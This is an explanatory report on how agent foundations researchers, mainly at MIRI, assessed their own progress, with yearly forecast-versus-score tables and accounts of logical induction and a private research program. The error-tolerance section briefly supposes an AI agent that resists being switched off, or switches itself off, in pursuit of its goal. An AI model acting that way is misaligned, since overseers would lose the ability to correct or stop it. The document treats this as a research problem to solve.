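# How Agent Theory Researchers Have Publicly Assessed Their Own Progress

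## What agent theorists study and why their progress is hard to judge

Agent theory, which most of its practitioners call agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, make decisions and hold goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system that nobody has built yet. Researchers in the field want to make alignment possible, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers, or humanity more broadly, intend. They suspect that nobody can reliably align a system much smarter than its designers without first understanding what it means for such a system to have a goal or to reason well.

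The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produced most of the early work. According to a strategy update from MIRI (2016), its primary goal since 2013 has been technical progress on alignment. Its research staff was small, growing from three people to six during 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

Other theorists work independently. John Wentworth, usually with David Lorell, studies whether different kinds of mind that learn from the same world end up with much the same concepts. Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI paid as an outside research associate in 2015, pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. *Theory*, part of Shallow Review's annual survey of AI safety research, summarizes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people want, and that defines what it means for two agents to be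 aligned. Steven Byrnes is only loosely an agent theorist. He starts from neuroscience, and in the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* he described his main project as reverse-engineering human social instincts. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) The field is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that Wentworth's area has one to ten full-time researchers, so the people who know a line of work well enough to judge it are often the people doing it.

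### Why theory first

MIRI gave its reasons in a research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by trial and error, had to produce an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. They argued that a system smarter than its programmers would produce many more such surprises, some of which could be catastrophic, so somebody would need to understand why the system should go on behaving well, in addition to having good test results.

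Researchers cannot explain why a particular system solves its problem until somebody builds the system, but they can start stating the problem now. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for intelligence in general what Claude Shannon had done for chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks out of bad branches. Building the full tree is infeasible, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

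Shannon had one advantage over them because everybody already agreed on the rules of chess. They acknowledged that engineers have often built things before finding the theory, but argued that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people. They accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant.

### The five research areas

MIRI sorted its open problems into five areas, and it later scored its own progress area by area.

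Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction make up one area. Ordinary probability theory deals with ignorance of facts and assumes that reasoners immediately see everything that follows from what they know, which no real reasoner does. Logical uncertainty is the problem of finding good rules for guessing at consequences one hasn't worked out. For example, someone who has looked at enough digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, without having proved it. They should also assign probabilities totaling no more than 100 percent to the claims that a computation outputs 3 and that it outputs 7, even if they have no idea what it outputs. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. In the standard model of ideal learning, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the learner sits outside its environment and receives one bit from it at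 a time, whereas a robot's processor is part of the environment the robot has to learn about.

A simple example in decision theory is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed and so recommends defection. But because the copies run the same code, they must make the same move, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two possible outcomes. Small changes make this easy case hard. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same move only 98 percent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general account of what would happen if a program did something it does not in fact do.

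Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. An AI system that considers replacing itself with an improved version faces the same difficulty. If it could predict everything the new version would do, the new version would not be smarter, so it has to trust its successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the current system does and that this reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this argument, because it shows that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

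Researchers who work on error tolerance assume that the programmers will get something wrong and need to fix it. For example, an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to keep people from pressing its off switch, since it will not reach the goal once it is off. If the programmers reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. The problem is to specify preferences that make the agent shut down when someone presses the switch, but neither cause nor prevent the press.

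Value specification concerns the goal a system is given. Suppose programmers train a system by labelling many scenes of happy people as good and many of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that human-shaped things should look happy, and a system that learned this rule might build smiling animatronic dolls.

### Why the usual measures fit badly

Machine learning researchers can often settle which of two methods is better by running both on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Agent theory has no benchmark, and it is hard to imagine one, because the field produces definitions and theorems. Other people can check a theorem, and MIRI even had a machine-checked proof for one of its 2015 results, on how one reasoning system can trust another. But a correct proof about the wrong definition is worth little, and the field has few good definitions. Alex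 Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he and his colleagues were still working out which mathematical objects to study. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* reviewed his readers' comments and noted that they did not settle what kind of field it is either.

Peer review covers only a small part of the output. In 2015, MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts for a public forum MIRI launched that year. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) lists two papers at a top AI conference, both with co-authors from elsewhere, and a few more at a smaller conference and at workshops. By then Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, considered the time spent on write-ups one of MIRI's main errors of 2016, and MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017. More refereeing would have only partly shown whether the work was making progress, because a referee in logic can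 judge whether a theorem is new and true but has no special knowledge of whether it will help anyone build safe AI. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, observed that none of the academic disciplines the work touches had embraced or fully evaluated it.

The deepest difficulty is that researchers intended the work for machines that did not exist when they began. Altair wrote in August 2025 that he spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and that he had never thought he needed an experiment. He argued that he could not experiment on powerful agents because none existed, and that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon he wanted to understand. One commenter replied that people are generally intelligent and at least sometimes behave like agents, and that current AI models are cheap to run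 tests on. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first really powerful AI if it explains nothing about people or current models. Altair had compared his field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without experiments, but the commenter suspected that computation is a rare case of an everyday idea that formalizes neatly. Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began in pure thought, from Galileo's notion of instantaneous velocity to information theory, and added that most experiments end up forgotten too.

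An experiment would help other people tell whether Altair had found the right definitions, though he may well be right that it would not help him find them. Not all theorists share his view. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, gets feedback by checking whether his mathematics fits ordinary physical systems, such as a box of gas.

When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public that October, someone asked how a layman with college mathematics should evaluate its work. Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, knew of no simple rule and advised looking for many separate lines of indirect evidence. He distinguished whether MIRI was working on the right problems from whether it was making reasonable progress on them. The signs he listed were mixed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "Logical Induction", MIRI's new paper on logical uncertainty, was important and theoretically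 interesting, but no leading decision theorist had publicly given MIRI's decision theory a significant endorsement.

### Four ways the research might help

Progress in agent theory is hard to judge partly because its supporters disagree about what it is for. Rice and Manheim reviewed published and informal arguments, consulted people who had taken positions, and found four different cases for the research. They also found that supporters often left it unclear which case they were making. Each case implies its own test of progress, though Rice and Manheim did not spell out the tests.

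The most modest case for the research, which they call incidental utility, is that it produces something useful to AI safety along the way. Wei Dai, for example, has defended decision theory because it helps people understand the failures that flawed decision procedures could cause. By this standard, finding and explaining one such failure counts as success. The standard is easy to meet, so meeting it doesn't help a funder decide whether to prefer this research to some other kind.

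MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, their word for making a topic clear enough to think about without constantly talking nonsense. They thought alignment was close to hopeless without it. Progress in deconfusion means people think more clearly, even if they don't end up with a finished theory, so it is very hard to see from outside. MIRI (2018) conceded that people had to discern its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that an imprecise theory is too many steps removed from real systems to help align them.

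The remaining two cases require a theory precise enough to build on through two or more levels of abstraction. To separate them, Rice and Manheim let P(x) mean that we can satisfactorily understand and predict how the advanced AI system x will act. In the precise-specification case, the theory has to let people build at least one system for which P holds, written ∃x P(x). Abram Demski of MIRI expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, without necessarily claiming to be working towards it. In the prediction case, P has to hold for every advanced AI system people build, including those whose inner workings nobody understands, written ∀x P(x). Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for this, but Wentworth did.

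These two aims allow very different evidence. Only an example can establish an existence claim, and the example here would be a working advanced AI system, so years without one don't refute the claim. A single counterexample can refute a universal claim, so if a theory is supposed to apply to arbitrary agents, critics can test it on a small neural network today. Wentworth's aim is the most ambitious of the four, yet it is the easiest for an outsider to test before anyone has reached it. Some critics doubt that a precise theory exists at all. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy. Others, such as Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that using such a theory would be practical for engineers.

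"Logical Induction" would be judged differently in each case. It gave researchers a clearer idea of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which counts as deconfusion. It did not show how to build an agent, and nobody can use it to predict what an arbitrary existing agent will do. An outsider who hears that researchers made sizable progress in some year therefore has to ask what goal that progress was towards.

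### Forecasts, milestones and verdicts

A forecast is a prediction of how much progress researchers will make by a certain date. MIRI's forecast for decision theory in 2016 was "modest" progress. A milestone is a particular result that researchers expect or hope to reach, with or without a date. Soares said in 2015 that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of five open problems within five years. A verdict is a judgment made afterwards, and it doesn't require a standard set in advance. For example, MIRI (2020) reported that research directions it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

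Four questions help in weighing any of these:

1. What did the researchers promise, and by when?
2. Who judged the result?
3. Could an outsider check the judgement?
4. What did the researchers do when they fell short?

Soares's milestone had a clear date but a less clear standard for success. A year later, he himself counted "Logical Induction" as serious progress on two of the five problems, maybe three. Anyone could read the paper, but he had not said beforehand what would count as serious progress, so a reader who disagreed could not cite a standard he had set. The last question is whether researchers respond to a missed milestone by changing their plans or by changing the standard, and it did not arise here because Soares judged the milestone met.

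The kinds of evidence also differ in what they can show. Scored forecasts can show whether researchers can predict their field's progress, but not whether the field is worthwhile, since somebody who correctly predicts little progress every year has a perfect record. Retrospective judgements can include things nobody foresaw and can be franker, but the judge picks the standard after seeing the result. Experiments can test whether a theory holds in a system that exists now, but researchers must still infer whether it would hold in a far more capable one. Outside reviewers have less at stake than the researchers, though they may also know the work less well. For the first paper in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the funder Open Philanthropy used one external and two internal reviewers and withheld their names, so readers can assess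 the reviewers' arguments but not their expertise.

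## MIRI's yearly forecasts and scores, 2015 to 2018

MIRI graded its own research for each year from 2015 to 2018. Nate Soares, the executive director, forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each of its five research areas, and MIRI later scored each area on the same scale: 1 for "limited" progress, 2 for "weak-to-modest", 3 for "modest", 4 for "modest-to-strong" and 5 for "sizable". Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who joined MIRI in December 2015, took over the forecasts for 2018.

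### What the numbers measure

Ten days into his job, Soares (2015) listed the measures MIRI used to judge its own success in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*. Most were easy to count, such as papers, forum posts, conferences attended and workshop attendees. He also listed progress on the core technical problems, and said MIRI tracked the countable things too because this progress was "a very fuzzy metric". The 1-to-5 scale was an attempt to put a number on that progress.

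MIRI based each score only on the year's best result. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it explained that ten modest results in decision theory would earn a 3, the same score as one modest result. This rule is reasonable for a field in which one good definition can matter more than many small theorems. But it makes each score depend on one judgement about one result, and MIRI gave no criteria for its five labels.

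Each forecast combines how likely an important result was with how large it would probably be. For naturalized induction in 2017, Soares thought small advances were likely and large insights unlikely, and the forecast was 2. For decision theory, he expected minor insights, with a somewhat better chance of large ones, and the forecast was 3. Because each forecast is a single number, readers can't tell a bad forecast from a good one followed by an unlikely event. If Soares had published his probabilities, readers could have checked whether events he gave a one-in-ten chance happened about one time in ten.

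The forecasts also partly reflect MIRI's plans, because Soares considered how many hours researchers would spend on each area. A forecast of 1 could mean that a problem looked very hard or that hardly anyone was going to work on it.

### When the forecasts became public, and who scored them

Outsiders can give a forecast full credit only if they could read it before the result was known. The four years differ a lot by this standard.

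MIRI published the expectations and outcomes for 2015 together, in a mid-2016 review of the year by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon (2016). That August, Soares wrote that earlier in 2016 he had noted down how much progress he thought MIRI had made in 2015 relative to his expectations. Neither he nor Bourgon pointed to a copy of those expectations written before the results were known, so readers have to take his word for them.

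MIRI published its 2016 forecasts in its August 2016 strategy update. Soares said he had made them earlier in the year, which may well be true, but by August he already had the year's main result. In the same post, MIRI promised "a sizable new logical uncertainty result" as soon as the writing was finished, and the forecast for logical uncertainty was "sizable".

Soares promised in that post to publish his forecasts early in the year from 2017 on, and he more or less did. He recorded the 2017 forecasts, which covered late March to December, on March 21, and MIRI published them on April 30. Garrabrant's 2018 forecasts covered February to December and came out in March in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

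All the scores came from inside MIRI. According to the 2018 plans, Soares and Garrabrant jointly scored 2015 to 2017. Garrabrant scored 2018 himself. He was also behind the biggest result of the period, so he was partly grading his own work. Outsiders could read much of that work and disagree with the scores, but the scores also covered results that MIRI had not yet written up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

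The table gives MIRI's scores from the March 2018 plans, with the forecast for the same year in brackets.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

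MIRI's documents agree on these figures, with one exception. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) listed the 2016 forecast for the first area as 3. Every earlier MIRI document that gives this forecast has "sizable" or 5, so the 3 is probably a mistake.

Eight of the 15 forecasts were exactly right, four were too low, and three were too high. The misses were 2 points for logical uncertainty in 2015, 3 points for Vingean reflection in each of 2016 and 2017, 2, 2 and 1 points for error tolerance, and 1 point for value specification in 2016. They total 14 points, an average error of about 0.93 points per forecast.

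Someone who knew nothing about the research and just repeated the previous year's score would have missed by 7 points in total over the ten forecasts for 2016 and 2017, an average of 0.7. Soares missed by 10, an average of 1.0. The comparison leaves out 2015 because the record starts that year.

The comparison is a little unfair to him, because he trailed the naive method only when Vingean reflection is included. In the other four areas, his forecasts were off by an average of 0.5 points, while the naive method would have been off by 0.75. His best forecast was for logical uncertainty in 2017, where he correctly predicted a fall from 5 to 2.

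These averages are only indicative because the scale is ordinal. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5, and MIRI itself warned that three "limited" scores do not amount to one "modest" score. Counting exact matches avoids this problem. Soares's forecast and the previous year's score each matched the actual score in five of the ten cases.

Soares's five forecasts for 2015 add up to 13, and so do the five scores. For 2016 both totals are 15, and for 2017 the forecasts total 8 and the scores 12, so he was not generally too optimistic. The same caution about adding up ranks applies, but he seems to have had a fair idea of how much MIRI would find in a year and a much poorer idea of where it would find it. That matters for an organization deciding which problems to put its few researchers on.

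### Logical induction

Most of the scores above 3 came from one line of work on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to claims one could settle by reasoning but hasn't yet.

It began with what Bourgon thought was probably MIRI's most important advance of 2015, though the work ran into the first days of 2016. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced in April that researchers had split the problem of logical uncertainty in two. One part was to respect logical relationships between claims, and the other was to respect observed frequencies, such as those of the digits of π.

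MIRI had an algorithm for each half, but the two methods seemed incompatible. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) granted that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own and said the interest lay in how they related. So the score of 5 for 2015 was largely for two results that mattered because of the puzzle they posed. MIRI had already made progress on that puzzle when Bourgon published the score. It is hard to know whether anyone would still call the 2015 work sizable if the puzzle had stayed unsolved.

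Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, solved it by treating probabilities as prices in a stock market. The setup has four parts:

- **Shares.** Every sentence φ in some formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price of that share. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.5, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents.
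- **Proofs.** A slow process publishes theorems over time. It might list, on day n, everything provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.
- **Traders.** A trader is a computer program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, based on the prices so far. Its running time may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of n.
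- **The criterion.** A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

Both halves of the problem follow from the criterion. Suppose a share in each of the claims "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" sells for 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each and collect $1.20. The program cannot output both numbers, so the trader will owe at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. Repeating this with a new program every day would earn the trader an unlimited amount. A logical inductor must therefore stop setting such prices, and it does so without anyone having to run the programs.

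Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 15 cents as n grows. A trader that sells one share each day pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so it makes about 5 cents a day on average. Unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, the only price that traders can't exploit in the long run is about 10 cents.

It isn't obvious that any market can satisfy the criterion, since there are infinitely many possible traders. Garrabrant and his co-authors first showed that for any single trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. They then combined the traders into one "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day, and set each day's prices for it in the same way.

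This works only because they required each strategy to vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price, a share will pay a dollar and everybody should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is worthless and everybody should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market could not settle at any price, but if its orders change smoothly, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

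There is better evidence for the importance of this result than MIRI's own score. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, several of them from 1950s and 1960s papers by the statisticians I. J. Good and Leonard Savage, among others. They built their algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. MIRI chose the list, but most of the properties came from other people, and any logician can check the proofs.

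The algorithm lacks three of the other five properties. One is incompatible with properties it already has. The algorithm is also too inefficient to use, and it cannot focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Its authors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Why Vingean reflection rose too

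Soares expected little progress in 2016 on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor. MIRI had seen no major advance there since late 2012, and he doubted there would be another without progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory. He was right that progress depended on better tools, but he did not foresee that they would be developed and produce results on Vingean reflection within the year.

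The old obstacle was Gödel's theorem on consistency proofs, which a logical inductor avoids by learning from experience. An inductor working from the axioms of arithmetic comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction exists up to some length, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that no contradiction exists at any length, so it does not violate Gödel's theorem. Mathematicians are in a similar position, since they rely on arithmetic without a proof from within arithmetic that it is consistent.

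Logical inductors can also assign probabilities to claims about their own probabilities, and they learn to give their future beliefs more weight than their present ones. A reasoner's future self resembles a smarter successor because it has had longer to think and has reached conclusions the reasoner doesn't have yet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, again lists logical inductors' strong trust in their own reasoning among the main consequences of the criterion.

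In its review of 2016, MIRI reported that logical induction had been "surprisingly useful" for several outstanding tiling problems, which concern how each agent in a chain can trust the next. MIRI scored its progress at 4, against a forecast of 1.

The second miss is harder to excuse because by March 2017 Soares knew that logical induction had helped with Vingean reflection. MIRI wrote in the April update that most of its progress in that area had come from these newer methods. He still forecast a 1, and MIRI again gave the year a 4, partly for significant progress on tiling. He may have expected researchers to spend little time on Vingean reflection, or thought they had already found the easy results.

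### The five open problems

Logical induction also bears on the longer-term milestone that Soares set in 2015, when someone asked what MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years. His main answer, which was more ambitious than the one he later measured himself against, was "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideally intelligent agent under simplifying assumptions that do not hold in the real world. A naturalized version would show how to build a safe AI by brute force, given unlimited computing power. Soares said that even with such power he would not know how to write a program that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

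He called five years a "pretty wildly optimistic" timeline for this, and added that he would be thrilled by concrete progress in any one of the areas in MIRI's technical agenda. In 2016 he described the milestone as serious progress on any of five open problems:

1. reasoning well, in the long run, about logical claims one cannot yet settle
2. identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal
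3. learning about an environment from inside it
4. working out what a system's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
5. reasoning about the behavior of smarter reasoners

Logical induction came out 15 months after Soares set the milestone. He credited it with serious progress on two or three of the five problems. The first is clearly one of them, and the scores suggest that the fifth is another. He had set an easy target, since progress on any one of the five would have met it, but the result was real and came early.

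The list leaves out error tolerance, so MIRI could meet the milestone without learning anything about how to keep control of an AI system. The paper's list of limitations shows that the larger goal of a fully naturalized AIXI was still a long way off.

### Error tolerance and value specification

The two areas most directly connected to safety, error tolerance (whether people can correct a system) and value specification (what goal it has), had the lowest scores. Neither scored above 2 in any year, and no other area scored below 2.

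The 2015 result for value specification is simple to explain, because MIRI had made it a low priority and expected little progress. Error tolerance was a mid-level priority that year, and Soares had expected modest progress. Bourgon reported that the work had mostly consisted of fixing minor defects in researchers' understanding of it. He suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for progress in areas such as logical uncertainty. The second possibility was hopeful, because work on logical uncertainty was going well.

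In 2016 MIRI gave error tolerance and value specification much more attention. Soares planned to put about half of the research effort into *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a new program led by Jessica Taylor that focused mainly on these two problems. He forecast a 3 for each, but error tolerance scored 1 and value specification 2. MIRI explained that the work was still at a very early stage and that its staff had spent much of the year writing up earlier results. Both explanations are plausible for the first year of a new program.

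The program did not get much further. For 2017, Soares forecast a 1 for each area, and they scored 2 and 1. In its review of that year, MIRI called the problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other work. By then, the researchers on the program had moved on to other projects.

Bourgon had hoped that progress in logical uncertainty might help with error tolerance, and one year is too little time to show whether logical induction eventually would. But logical induction had improved the score for Vingean reflection almost at once, and it did nothing comparable for error tolerance. The scores are consistent with MIRI being good at the theory of ideal reasoning but not having found a productive approach to the problem of control. They cannot show whether this was because control is harder or because MIRI's mathematicians were better suited to the other problems.

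### New categories and the 2018 scores

When Garrabrant took over the forecasts, he reorganized the research areas. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models". Most of MIRI's work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification went into "robust delegation", which covers building capable agents that people can trust to act for them. He added "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping parts of an AI system from pursuing goals of their own, and a category for everything else.

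MIRI translated the old figures into the new categories. The next table combines them with the 2018 scores from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), again with forecasts in brackets.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 1 (3) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 (2) |
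| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 (2) |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 (2) |

The merger makes the earlier forecasts look more accurate than they were. Each figure for robust delegation equals the highest of the three old figures, which is consistent with counting only the best result. In 2016 Soares had been 3 points too low on Vingean reflection, 2 points too high on error tolerance and 1 point too high on value specification. The new table replaces those three errors with a single error of 1 point. It also removes his 2-point error on error tolerance in 2015. Across all three years, the merger raises the share of exact forecasts from 8 in 15 to 6 in 9 and lowers the average error from 0.93 to 0.67.

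In its 2018 plans, MIRI warned that the new categories make the 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they were. It also gave the full figures in the old categories, which the calculation above requires. The warning does not mention that the new categories also hide the low scores for error tolerance and value specification, so the new table shows no score below 2 before 2018.

The plans also give the 2018 forecasts in the old categories: 3 for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, 3 for decision theory, 2 for Vingean reflection, 2 for error tolerance and 1 for value specification. MIRI never published scores for these forecasts. Garrabrant scored 2018 only in the new categories, so the scores for error tolerance and value specification end in 2017.

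In the new categories, his forecasts were right for two areas and too high for the other three, with an average error of 0.8 points. His grading was strict. The largest public result in decision theory, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which programs are penalized for modeling each other, received a 2. The best result in robust delegation was probably his colleague Sam Eisenstat's proof, which solves a version of the tiling problem for agents with logical uncertainty, and it received only a 1. He gave a 2 to the category that contained "Embedded Agency", the broad introduction to the field he wrote with Abram Demski.

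The low 2018 score for embedded world-models depends on which year one result is counted towards. Eisenstat had also found a way to handle a basic problem in logical uncertainty with ordinary Bayesian probability. That problem had been one of the reasons for developing alternatives such as logical induction. Garrabrant rated the result a 2, but he counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat found it, although the write-up appeared in 2018. Counting it towards 2018 would have raised that year's score to 2, and the 2017 score would still have been 2.

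MIRI did not want readers to take the 2018 scores as a measure of its overall progress. The scores covered only published work, and MIRI had kept a larger share of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected when he made the forecasts. That could explain why all three of his errors were in the same direction, but the research may also have gone worse than he expected, and an outsider cannot tell which. MIRI decided not to register forecasts for 2019 because it was too hard to predict what it would disclose.

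## MIRI's private research program and the 2020 statement that it had failed

The scores for 2015 to 2018 leave out the research that MIRI's leaders came to care about most. In early 2017 they started a separate program that involved writing software as well as proving theorems, and they kept nearly all of it private. They had high hopes for it in 2018 and some misgivings in 2019, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. Outsiders can follow this change of mind only through MIRI's announcements.

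### What MIRI set out to do

According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI significantly shifted its effort in 2017 towards alignment research that lends itself to experiments in code. The ideas came from Soares, his 2014 research agenda co-author Benya Fallenstein, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI described the program, which had three themes, in a long post in November 2018. The post appeared under Soares's name, but several MIRI staff helped write it.

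The most ambitious part of the program was to find new low-level foundations for optimization. Developers train most current AI systems by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. Nobody decides what each number is for, so it is hard to tell afterwards what the network's goals are. MIRI wanted a method that could be applied as widely but would produce systems people could understand and align. It did not expect the method to match gradient descent for speed or convenience.

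Soares explained the worry with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection is a powerful search for organisms that pass on their genes, but the people it produced pursue other things, such as ice cream, and use birth control. He feared that AI developers would get the same result from gradient descent, which can also produce intelligence without the developers understanding what they are doing.

Another theme was to find parts of cognition that people could follow as cognition, without returning to earlier attempts to make AI readable by writing explicit symbolic rules. The last theme was to experiment on some alignment problems, which MIRI did not name, that were "deeper" than any previously put into computational environments.

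Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language in which every expression has a type, such as "list of whole numbers", and the compiler rejects a program whose types do not match. MIRI's programmers also drew on type theory, the mathematics behind such checks. In a rich enough type system, a type can state a theorem, and any program of that type proves it. MIRI told potential recruits that this work offered clear feedback because they could see whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof, which is an advantage over purely verbal argument.

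The program also let MIRI grow. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now thought that good engineers could help. At the end of 2017, it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was about to join, which would bring the team to 20.

MIRI was optimistic about the research but set no dates or milestones for it. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually lead to ways to attack every basic problem in aligning AI systems that perform limited tasks. He also called the work "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would think it had no practical interest.

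### Deconfusion as the standard

Soares said a result excited him for how much deconfusion it brought, not for what engineers could do with it.

At ten, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out, although he was not as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, who founded the theory of infinite sets.

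His next example was conversations about AI risk in 1998, which tended to go in circles. Even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said things like "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip all that by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In physics, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism, guided by intuitions he could not state formally. James Clerk Maxwell read these notes and expressed their content in a few equations.

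Soares also said he was still confused about what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Nobody worries that a Go program will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board, while a dangerous AI system would reason about the real world. Doing so can't require knowing the laws of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world while believing that spirits filled the forest. Soares thought nobody could state the alignment problem precisely until somebody could state such distinctions precisely.

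He chose logical induction from MIRI's own work. He cared less about the algorithm than about researchers now being able to write down a theory where they had none a few years earlier. He complained that no AI venue would publish a paper whose point was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less confused.

Deconfusion is a reasonable aim, but researchers are poor judges of whether they have achieved it. Someone who feels less confused may have understood the problem, or may have got used to a mistake. In the examples from mathematics and physics, we can tell that the confusion went away because other people could use the new concepts. Students learn Cantor's theory, and engineers rely on Maxwell's equations. Soares stressed that deconfusion can pass from one person to another. The best available test is therefore whether other people can use the concepts,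 and MIRI could not apply it widely while it kept the research private.

Soares answered that MIRI was at the stage of Faraday's notebooks, and that most scientists could sensibly wait for Maxwell's equations. This is fair for young research, but in the meantime outsiders have only the researchers' own reports to go on. Soares wrote that many at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. If he had published a list of those feats, outsiders could later have asked which ones MIRI had achieved, even without learning how.

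### Why MIRI kept the research private

Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI kept most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, not just the new program.

One reason was that a theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought MIRI should spread its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This guards against rounding errors and will never make ordinary calculations faster. But the discoveries might instead be like probability theory, which cannot by itself recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the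 machine learning methods that can. Soares did not think anyone could tell beforehand which of the two a new insight would resemble.

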